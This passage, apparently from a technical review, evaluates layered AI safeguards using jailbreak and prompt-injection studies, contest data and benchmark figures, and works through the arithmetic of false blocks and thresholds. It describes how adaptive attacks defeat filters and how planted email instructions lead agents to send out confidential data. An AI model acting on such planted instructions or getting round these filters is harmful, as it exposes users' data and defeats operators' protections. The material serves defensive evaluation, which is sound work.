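The perturbation aggregator appeared to make Llama-2 easier to attack: 50% of attacks succeeded against the protected model, compared with 15% against the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by giving both configurations the same prompts. On prompts found by searching against the aggregator, the bare model gave a harmful reply 42% of the time and the protected model 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

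Most of the apparent harm therefore came from better prompts. The search against the aggregator happened to find attacks that also worked on the bare model, so the original 15% had understated how vulnerable Llama-2 was. Attack success rates from two separate searches depend on the searches as well as the safeguards, so a fair comparison must use identical prompts.

### The stack refused most harmless prompts

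Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the stack 100 harmless prompts that JailbreakBench pairs with its harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a filter blocked the prompt or the model declined.

Vicuna alone refused 8 of the 100 prompts. Adding the seven safeguards one at a time led it to refuse 60 different prompts in total. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. These extra refusals came from an interaction between safeguards. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Luck in an attack search can't explain the difference, because nobody searched for these prompts and all three runs gave the same result.

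Without the guard model, the tradeoff was especially poor, because the six-member stack refused 82% of the harmless prompts and still let 57% of the attacks succeed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds to block 1% of 805 general instructions, which looked safe, but at that setting the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless benchmark prompts. The full stack answered only two of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal. Those prompts are written to resemble harmful ones, so an application would probably see fewer refusals on ordinary traffic.

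### How far these results reach

Every attack is a single message, and both targets are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. The attacker is always the user. No test plants an instruction in a document or gives the model tools, so the study doesn't measure prompt injection. It also doesn't pair an injection detector on the input with a separate harm filter on the output, the arrangement most applications use.

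The grading is less certain than it appears in the tables. When the grader received the same text twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, most of which a second grader then found harmful. One of the two researchers read 618 replies, mostly ones the grader had trouble with, without seeing its verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated labels. Using the human labels where they exist raises the attack success rates by up to six percentage points. That is too small to explain the gap between 3% and 74%, but it is as large as many of the differences between the weaker safeguards.

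The finding about pairs is also limited, because none of the four pairs included the guard model and three consisted entirely of safeguards that had no measurable effect alone. Unsurprisingly, combining two filters that don't work gives a pair that doesn't work. These results don't show whether two capable filters add to each other's protection under an adaptive attack.

### Fixed attacks give a more favourable result

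Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, combined capable filters on both the input and output sides of the model. They started with 19 published attacks and 15 defences and kept five attacks that worked well on undefended models. An attack counted as successful on a harmful goal if any attempt succeeded within its budget of at most 80 queries per goal.

Their recommended two-stage pipeline has PromptGuard and a 20-billion-parameter guard model on the input, and Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output. The table gives the average reduction in attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5:

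| Configuration | Reduction in attack success |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard alone, on the input | 54.0% |
| 20-billion-parameter guard alone, on the input | 70.1% |
| Both input guards | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard alone, on the output | 67.0% |
| WildGuard alone, on the output | 70.8% |
| Both output guards | 83.7% |
| All four guards | 94.6% |

Every combination beat its best member by at least 11 points, though the two stages still overlap somewhat. The input guards left 17.7% of the original attack success and the output guards left 16.3%. If they failed independently, together they would leave 2.9%, but they left 5.4%. This comparison is rough because averages over several attacks and models don't multiply exactly. Adding another output guard and a third stage that rewrites the prompt before the model reads it brought the reduction in attack success to 97.4%.

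The two-stage pipeline also achieved reductions of 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer models tested with a different set of 200 harmful goals. It refused 8.0% and 7.2%, respectively, of 250 harmless prompts chosen to be near the safety boundary.

These figures are for attacks selected in tests without defences. Luo and Han acknowledge that this selection may have missed attacks aimed at particular safeguards. That omission can matter a lot, since the likelihood filter that completely stopped a fixed attack did not stop a tailored one at all.

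Luo and Han, like Xin and colleagues, give good reason to expect that filtering both input and output will stop most copies of known jailbreaks, and that the output filter will catch some of what the input filter misses. A team whose main problem is users pasting prompts from the internet can rely on this evidence. Alotaibi and Ahmed, however, show that such figures can't replace a test with an attacker who studies the pipeline, and that even an adaptive test needs more than one kind of attack.

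### Tests of production systems

Developers and outside testers have also attacked pipelines that guard commercial models. They tested far stronger systems than Vicuna and mostly looked for *universal* jailbreaks, single strategies that work on many harmful questions in a field, so their results are not joint miss rates.

#### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of four filter designs around its Claude models. Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

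| Filter design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, with their scores combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

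The separate filters, the design closest to the usual pair, had the worst rate. That fits the earlier evidence that an output filter works better when it can read the prompt. But the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none by chance roughly 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty rules during the series.

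Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last design. In shadow mode on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries, so its resistance did not depend on refusing large numbers of ordinary requests. No tester in the programme found an attack that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. Testers in the programme had also found no such attack on the third design, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find an attack therefore shows only what that group could do with the time and tools it had.

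Cunningham and colleagues also compared how their detectors ranked about 7,000 stored attack exchanges. The probe's ranking matched the external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' rankings matched each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. This is evidence that different kinds of detectors can complement each other, although the attacks were fixed and they tuned the combination on the same data.

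#### Four commercial systems compared

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four commercial systems in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an independent research group. They combined 67 known building blocks into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran the same attacks on every system. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking.

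| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the systems is far too wide to be chance. But such jailbreaks could still exist despite the two zeros. With none in 1,000 random attacks, the true share could be about 0.3%, and the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to its target, so their test resembles Luo and Han's more than Alotaibi and Ahmed's. Because they attacked each product as a whole, the results don't show how much protection came from the filters and how much from the model's own training.

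#### The UK government's testers

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the effort for certain categories of request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, as UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) noted. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

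Hours of expert effort are easier to interpret than a percentage because they indicate who could carry out the attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's red-team lead, one model took about five hours to break on a narrow category of biological misuse that its developer had specifically protected against. The speaker warned that robustness varies widely by subject, and attributed the improvements to targeted investment by the companies, for example in separate classifiers around the model. An application's developers therefore can't assume that a model with strong protection against weapons questions has equally strong protection against abusive replies.

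## Testing prompt-injection defences by what the application does

A jailbreak test usually ends with a person or a model judging whether the reply is harmful. That isn't enough for an application with tools, because an action can be harmful even when the reply looks ordinary. Suppose an assistant obeys an instruction planted in an email, sends a confidential figure to a stranger, and then gives the employee a good summary of her inbox. The summary contains nothing that a toxicity filter would flag or that would alert the employee. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) studied this kind of concealment through a public contest with 13 models and 41 scenarios, which produced more than 8,000 successful attacks.

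Researchers therefore score what the application does. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and consumer tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, scores an attack by checking the state of the simulated environment, as *NOMOS* (2026) notes. For example, an attack meant to send a payment to a certain account succeeds if the payment is there. This avoids the unreliable graders that troubled Alotaibi and Ahmed, but it only detects harm that the test's designers specified in advance.

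### Four stages of an attack

A planted instruction has to get through four stages before it causes harm:

- **Retrieved:** the application fetches the text that contains the instruction and gives it to the model.
- **Undetected:** no filter flags it.
- **Obeyed:** the model calls the tool that the attacker wants.
- **Correctly executed:** the call has the right arguments, such as the attacker's address and the stolen figure.

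An attack that fails at one stage does not test the later ones. For example, if the search never returns the attacker's email, the filter never checks it. A tester who records only the final outcome would still credit the filter with stopping the attack.

### LLMail-Inject: a contest scored stage by stage

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest that recorded every stage. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different prompts. Each submission was an email to a simulated user with an AI assistant, written to make the assistant send an email with specified content to a specified address.

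The contest had four retrieval levels. In Level 1, the assistant summarised two emails, one of them the attacker's, and in Level 2 it summarised ten. In Level 3, the attacker's email also had to rank among the ten most relevant to the user's question. Level 4 worked the same way, but the attacker had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email.

The organisers used five defence configurations:

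- **Spotlighting** marks the emails as untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. It changes the prompt and flags nothing.
- **Prompt Shield** is Microsoft's commercial text classifier.
- **The LLM judge** is a language model that reads the emails and flags injections.
- **TaskTracker** compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed.
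- **All** combines the four, so an attack has to get past every one of them.

The organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts in their calibration set. Contestants knew which defence they faced and how it worked. After each submission, they learned which stages it had passed and could try again without penalty. They did not know the system prompt or the tool's exact name, and they couldn't see the assistant's reply.

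#### Flagged emails were more dangerous

The platform ran the model even when a detector had flagged the email, which amounts to shadow mode. Abdelnabi and colleagues could therefore count what the flagged emails would have done. The table gives rounded counts for the first phase, with each percentage taken from the top of its column:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
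| Model called the email tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Recipient also correct | 6,100 (3.4%) | 28,600 (15.6%) |
| Content also correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Flagged emails were about seven times as likely as unflagged ones to achieve the attacker's whole goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which changes that help an email avoid detection tend to make the model less likely to follow the email's instructions.

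This breaks a common shortcut for estimating residual harm. Suppose a team knew that the detectors missed about half of the emails, and that 6.7% of all emails (24,400 of 363,000) led to the right action when nothing stopped them. Multiplying the two gives a residual harm rate of 3.3%, or about 12,000 emails. In fact only 3,000 unflagged emails succeeded, which is 0.8%. The correct calculation uses the success rate among the emails that the detectors missed:

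residual harm rate = miss rate × success rate among missed attacks = 0.50 × 1.7% ≈ 0.8%

Multiplying the miss rates of two filters usually makes the pair look safer than it is. Here, multiplying the detectors' miss rate by the rate at which the model follows attacks makes the application look four times as dangerous as it was, because the detectors tended to miss attacks that the model ignored.

The factor of four is probably too high for the detectors themselves. Spotlighting never flags anything, so every email sent against it alone counts as unflagged. Nearly all of these emails failed against one of the two target models when that model had to read ten emails. Some contestants also sent emails that were not attacks, to probe the defences. Both kinds of email add failures to the unflagged column.

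#### Success per email and success per team

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase met every objective, but many teams eventually succeeded because they could keep trying. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report what share of the teams that attempted a task solved it. The middle column below covers Level 4 with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The last column covers all four levels, but only the teams that eventually succeeded.

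| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | 16.6% | not reported |

Stacking the four defences roughly halved the attackers' success rate compared with the best single defence, a smaller drop than the separate rates suggest. If each team's chances against the four defences were independent, about 4% of teams would have beaten all four separately, and fewer should have beaten them all with one email. Skilled teams probably did well against every defence, and weaker teams may never have attempted the hardest configuration.

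The standard deviations are well above the averages in the last column, so some teams needed far fewer attempts than average. A real attacker would also rarely get the stage-by-stage feedback that contestants had. The ranking of the defences is more reliable than the averages, since it stayed similar when Abdelnabi and colleagues looked only at teams that had solved several tasks.

#### How much the detectors overlap

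After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on the 25,323 different prompts from the first phase that had made the model call the tool. They report how many prompts each detector caught alone and in combination, so we can compare the joint miss rates with the rates we would expect if the detectors missed prompts independently. They ran TaskTracker on several language models, and the table includes the versions that use Phi-3 and Phi-4, two small models from Microsoft.

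| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 39.6% and 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 0.07 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 39.6% and 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 0.18 |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 23.9% and 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 0.32 |

All three pairs of detectors jointly miss more attacks than they would if their misses were independent, and the misses of the two TaskTracker versions overlap the most. Replacing the Phi-3 version with the text classifier, which misses far more attacks on its own, gives almost the same joint miss rate (7.6% compared with 7.3%). This is good evidence that a weak detector of a different kind can add as much as a stronger one of the same kind.

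The LLM judge alone missed 0.6% of the prompts (about 150), and adding the text classifier and both TaskTrackers lowered that to 0.2% (about 50). On 1,000 workplace emails from the Enron archive, the combined detectors flagged 10% of harmless messages, compared with 5% for the judge alone.

These figures measure overlap only among input detectors, because none of the detectors checks the resulting tool call. Contestants wrote many of the prompts to beat one particular detector, which may have reduced the overlap.

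#### The second phase and newer models

For the second phase, the organisers improved the detectors, added defensive instructions to the system prompt, and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. When GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, no submission beat the full set of defences. The organisers made all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the result which ones mattered. Some of the new attacks were also harder to detect. The original text classifier caught 60% of the tool-triggering prompts from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second.

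Abdelnabi and colleagues then replayed the collected attacks, unchanged, on models that the contestants had never targeted. GPT-4o carried out 58% of them, GPT-5 mini 47% and GPT-5, at high reasoning, 23%. Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to resist injection, carried out 32%. On earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, Meta SecAlign had scored below 5% and GPT-5 at most 0.2%. A low score against a small set of template attacks was therefore a poor guide to how these models handle emails written by hundreds of motivated people.

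The replays used prompts that people had already selected or refined through competition, so the percentages don't show how often an average attempt succeeds. In a separate trial, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from a summary of the contestants' techniques. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 did not revise the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

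### LlamaFirewall: an input scanner and a reasoning auditor

LLMail-Inject reports attack success but not task utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes under each defence. The two figures need to be read together because an agent that never acts has an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero.

AgentDojo measures both. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) lists its 97 user tasks as 16 in banking, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in a general office workspace. AgentDojo's designers combined these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

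Chennabasappa and colleagues used AgentDojo to test two parts of Meta's LlamaFirewall together: PromptGuard 2 on the input side and AlignmentCheck on the output side. AlignmentCheck, which ran on Llama 4 Maverick, audits the agent's reasoning and actions.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Task utility |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
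| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

To find out what independence would predict, we have to start from the attacks that succeeded without a guardrail. PromptGuard 2 let through 7.53 / 17.63, or 42.7%, of those, and AlignmentCheck let through 2.89 / 17.63, or 16.4%. The prediction is then:

17.63% × 0.427 × 0.164 = 1.23%

The measured rate was 1.75%, so the pair let through about 40% more attacks than it would have if the two guardrails' misses were independent. Among the attacks that succeeded without protection, φ is about 0.16. AlignmentCheck stopped 84% of these attacks but only 77% of those that PromptGuard 2 missed.

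Multiplying the two attack success rates, 7.53% and 2.89%, would give 0.22%, which is too low by a factor of eight. More than four in five attacks failed without any guardrail because of the model's own resistance. Both rates already include that resistance, so multiplying them counts it twice.

The pair is still clearly better than either part at stopping attacks. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 reduced successful attacks by more than three quarters and lowered utility by 4.3 percentage points. Adding PromptGuard 2 to AlignmentCheck removed about 40% of the remaining attacks and lowered utility by only 0.4 points. A team that already runs AlignmentCheck, which is slow and needs a large model, therefore has good reason to run the lightweight PromptGuard 2 as well.

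This is Meta's own evaluation, and its method probably favours the guardrails. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed public recordings of ten models doing the tasks, once without attacks and once under a single fixed attack called "important instructions". They ran no live agents, and nobody adapted the attack to the guardrails. They acknowledge that the attack represents a narrow class, and that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

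Replaying recordings also affects what counts as stopping an attack. A recorded attack counted as stopped if either guardrail flagged the conversation at any point, even after the harmful action.

The utility score has a similar gap, because the test did not measure whether an agent could still finish the user's task after a guardrail correctly flagged and dropped a page the agent needed. The test did remove a completed task from the score if a guardrail wrongly flagged it in a run without attacks.

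### A firewall on each side of the tool

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a different pair, placed on either side of each tool. Their names for the two parts describe the tool's input and output, which is the reverse of the model's:

- **The Minimizer**, or tool-input firewall, reads what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private information that the task doesn't need. From the model's side it is an output filter.
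- **The Sanitizer**, or tool-output firewall, reads what the tool returns and rewrites it without suspected injections before the agent sees it. From the model's side it is an input filter.

Both are language models with a fixed prompt, and both receive the user's original request. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, again under a fixed attack:

| Configuration | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
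|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The Minimizer stopped more than two thirds of the successful attacks, mainly attempts to extract private data. But the Sanitizer stopped all of them, so adding the Minimizer gave no further protection. It also reduced utility by about 16 points in runs without attacks, because it sometimes removed information needed for the task.

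The Minimizer may still be useful. When one filter catches every case in a test set, the other's incremental detection rate is undefined, so the pair needs to be tested on harder attacks. The Sanitizer alone also reduced attack success from 56% to zero on a version of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on the basic attacks in InjecAgent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that if such a simple defence gets near-perfect scores, the benchmarks can't show which defences are better.

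#### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults that distort the scores. In AgentDojo, some injections replace text that the user's task depends on, such as the items and amounts in a bill the agent is supposed to pay. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. In another task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the scoring code requires the recipient's inbox to gain exactly one message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. With no defence in place, fixing such problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

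The effect was larger in Agent Security Bench, where an attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool that the attacker controls. The benchmark added these tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%. Most of the original successes therefore came from the benchmark's design and were weak evidence about injection.

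Such errors are easy to overlook because the results look plausible. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited one agent-security benchmark, found four classes of defect, and used recorded agent behaviour to measure how much each one changed the main result.

#### The Sanitizer under a stronger attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues made the test harder by attacking AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. They first used a standard AgentDojo attack, then seven templates of their own, and finally a language model that had information about the defence and refined its attack over ten rounds of feedback.

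The standard attack never got past the Sanitizer, but 30% of attacks had succeeded by the end of the third stage. PromptArmor, a similar defence that uses a language model to find and delete injections, let through 8% of attacks at the first stage and 75.5% in total. Testing with only a fixed attack would have made both defences look strong and put them eight percentage points apart, but the gap against a determined attacker was more than 45 points.

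The attacks in this experiment targeted the Sanitizer alone. The Minimizer might have helped with the 30% that got through, so the value of using the two together remains unmeasured.

### Harder benchmarks in 2026

#### Tasks that contain legitimate instructions

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, focus on utility. They point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, and that AgentDojo's documents and web pages rarely contain helpful instructions. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent follow a fixed plan and ignore every instruction it finds. But a real shopping site may tell the agent to log in before checkout, and an agent that ignores this can't buy anything.

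AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in which the agent has to replan and follow some instructions from outside sources. Li and colleagues used the same fixed attack as Meta, and told the agents not to ask users for confirmation. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
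|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 53% | 9% |

PIGuard is an input classifier like PromptGuard 2. Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL use the user's request to restrict which tools the agent may use or what it may do with outside data. CaMeL stopped every attack because it stopped everything, including legitimate tasks. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent has seen any outside data, so it could not complete any task that required a change of plan.

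The LlamaFirewall evaluation left out the agent's utility under attack. PromptGuard 2 did not reduce utility when there was no attack, but under attack it reduced utility from 56% to 21%. When it flags a tool result, the test setup discards the whole result, including the information that the agent needs. PromptGuard 2 also stopped 28% of attacks, compared with 57% in Meta's test, although the agents and tasks differ.

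Meta SecAlign had the best balance in this table, but Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. Meta SecAlign's 32% on LLMail-Inject is a better guide to how well it resists determined attackers.

#### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces the fixed attack with an automated search. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask, and learns only whether an injection worked. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposes one new injection in each of six rounds, a far smaller search than the 720 candidates per request that Alotaibi and Ahmed used.

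Even so, attack success rose sharply for several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

All of these defences except DRIFT are input filters. DataFilter uses a language model to clean tool results, much as the Sanitizer does. Neither AgentDyn nor AutoDojo includes the Sanitizer, so DataFilter's result is the closest indication of how the Sanitizer might perform.

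The choice of agent matters as much here as with jailbreaks. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time even with no defence, so every defence appeared to work.

Attack success also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by this measure, from fully specified requests, such as a change to a stated address, to open-ended ones, such as doing whatever is on a to-do list at a given URL. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17% of the fully specified tasks and 54% of the open-ended ones. If the user has told the agent to follow a document, a filter has little basis for distinguishing the document's legitimate instructions from planted ones. A test set of mostly precise requests would therefore overstate how well an input filter protects an application whose users delegate more.

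Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better than those that try to recognise injections. Progent held the adaptive attack's success rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini and reduced utility by at most seven points. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. ROPE, which checks whether the values in a sensitive action came from the user, also held up well and reduced utility by at most seven points, although Ma and colleagues developed it themselves.

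None of these defences performs best on every test. Progent looks like a good choice on AgentDojo's mostly predictable tasks, but GPT-4o completed only 7% of AgentDyn's tasks when using it. Progent could be a reasonable choice for an agent that pays bills from a fixed list, but probably not for one that handles open-ended errands.

*INFUSE* (2026) found that chat-safety classifiers transferred poorly to instructions planted in an agent's environment. It tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 runs. Strengthening the agent's own instructions was the most effective single measure, although the effect on utility varied by model.

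## False blocks, thresholds and ways of combining verdicts

A filter that blocks attacks also blocks some legitimate requests, and two filters together usually block more of these requests than either does alone. The increase depends on the filters' thresholds and the rule for combining their verdicts, both of which a team can change without retraining either filter.

### How false blocks add up

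Suppose an input filter wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, an output filter wrongly blocks 3%, and the application stops whatever either one flags. The bounds for joint detection apply here too. The total is 3% if the output filter flags everything that the input filter flags, and 5% if no request triggers both. If the false alarms are independent, it is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 1 − 0.9506 = 4.94%

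When two filters flag many of the same inputs and outputs, they catch fewer attacks between them, but they also block fewer legitimate requests, because a request that both flag is blocked only once. An ideal pair would catch different attacks but make the same mistakes on legitimate traffic, so a team needs to count overlap separately for attacks and legitimate requests.

The formula fails if a safeguard also changes what the model writes, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which refused 83% of harmless prompts.

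A rate per request also understates what users notice. At 4.94%, someone who sends 20 requests has about a 64% chance of at least one false block, if each request carries the same risk. In practice, false blocks probably cluster on certain subjects, so most users might rarely be blocked, while a nurse who often asks about overdoses might be blocked every day.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

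Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and the pair catches 95% of attacks. In a million requests:

- There are 1,000 attacks, and the pair blocks 950 of them.
- There are 999,000 legitimate requests, and the pair blocks 4.94% of them, or about 49,350.
- Attacks therefore make up 950 of about 50,300 blocked requests, or 1.9%.

The general formula uses q for the share of requests that are attacks, D for the joint detection rate and F for the pair's false block rate:

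precision = qD / (qD + (1 − q)F)

Better detection barely raises precision. Precision would rise only to 2.0% if the pair caught every attack, but to 3.7% if the false block rate, F, were halved. F would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the blocked requests to be attacks.

Whether 52 false blocks per attack is too many depends on the consequences of a block. If a customer only has to rephrase a question, and a missed attack could expose a database, that rate may be acceptable. It is much harder to justify if the operator suspends accounts after a block or pays someone to review each block.

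Published precision figures usually come from test sets with far more attacks than real traffic. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their own detector of injections and jailbreaks on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples. They report a precision of 99.6%, but about 73% of the samples are attacks. (That share follows from the F1 of 84.44% that they give for a program that flags everything.) The last column below applies their detection and false positive rates to traffic with one attack per 1,000 requests:

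| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positives | F1 | Precision on the benchmarks | Precision at one attack per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| Lower | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 2.3% |

The lower threshold has the better F1, but in a million requests with 1,000 attacks, it would catch 35 more attacks and block about 32,000 more legitimate requests. F1 on a test set made up mostly of attacks is therefore a poor guide to choosing a threshold.

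### Choosing the two thresholds together

A team that can tolerate 2% false blocks might allow each filter 1%. This is simple, but it often doesn't give the highest joint detection. The team can instead compare every pair of thresholds that keeps combined false blocks within 2% and pick the pair that detects the most.

In this invented example, half of the failures are injections that only the input filter can catch, and half are toxic replies that only the output filter can catch. Each filter has three possible thresholds:

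| False block rate | Injections the input filter catches | Toxic replies the output filter catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.0% | 85% | 60% |
| 1.5% | 88% | 75% |

Joint detection is the average of the two detection rates. The grid below adds the false block rates, which gives the highest possible total, so the pairs shown stay within 2% however the false blocks overlap:

| | Output filter at 0.5% | Output filter at 1.0% | Output filter at 1.5% |
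|---|---|---|---|
| **Input filter at 0.5%** | 60.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| **Input filter at 1.0%** | 62.5% | 72.5% | over budget |
| **Input filter at 1.5%** | 64.0% | over budget | over budget |

The even split catches 72.5% of failures. Moving half a percentage point of the budget from the input filter to the output filter raises this to 77.5%, because the share of toxic replies caught rises by 15 points while the share of injections caught falls by 5.

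The best pair changes with the mix of failures. If 90% are injections, the same three ways of spending the whole budget give:

| Input filter | Output filter | Joint detection, 50% injections | Joint detection, 90% injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 64.0% | 83.2% |

The best choice is now to give most of the budget to the input filter, although neither filter has changed. Weighting failures by severity has the same effect. An operator who considers an unauthorised payment ten times as bad as a rude reply should count each injection that causes such a payment ten times.

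Measuring how much the two filters' false blocks overlap can show that a better pair of thresholds fits within the limit on false blocks. If the input filter has a false-block rate of 1.0%, the output filter has a rate of 1.5%, and the overlap is 0.5 percentage points, their combined rate is 2.0% rather than the 2.5% given by adding their rates. With equal numbers of injections and toxic replies, that pair catches 80% of them overall.

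Averaging works here only because each failure has one filter that can catch it. For jailbreaks, which both filters might catch, a team has to count the cases flagged by at least one filter at each pair of thresholds. If it logs the filters' scores as well as their verdicts, it can do this for every pair without rerunning the test. It then needs to check the best pair on fresh data, because the best result out of many is often partly due to luck.

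Anthropic has used this method. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier that guarded Claude against questions about chemical weapons. They kept the combination that detected the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on conversations of several turns from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations;
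- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look harmful.

Sharma and colleagues then checked the system on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The guarded system refused over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts were fixed in advance, though some were designed to get around classifiers. The researchers kept the attack techniques out of the training data, but may have used the same attempts to choose the thresholds.

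### What tuning for each dataset hides

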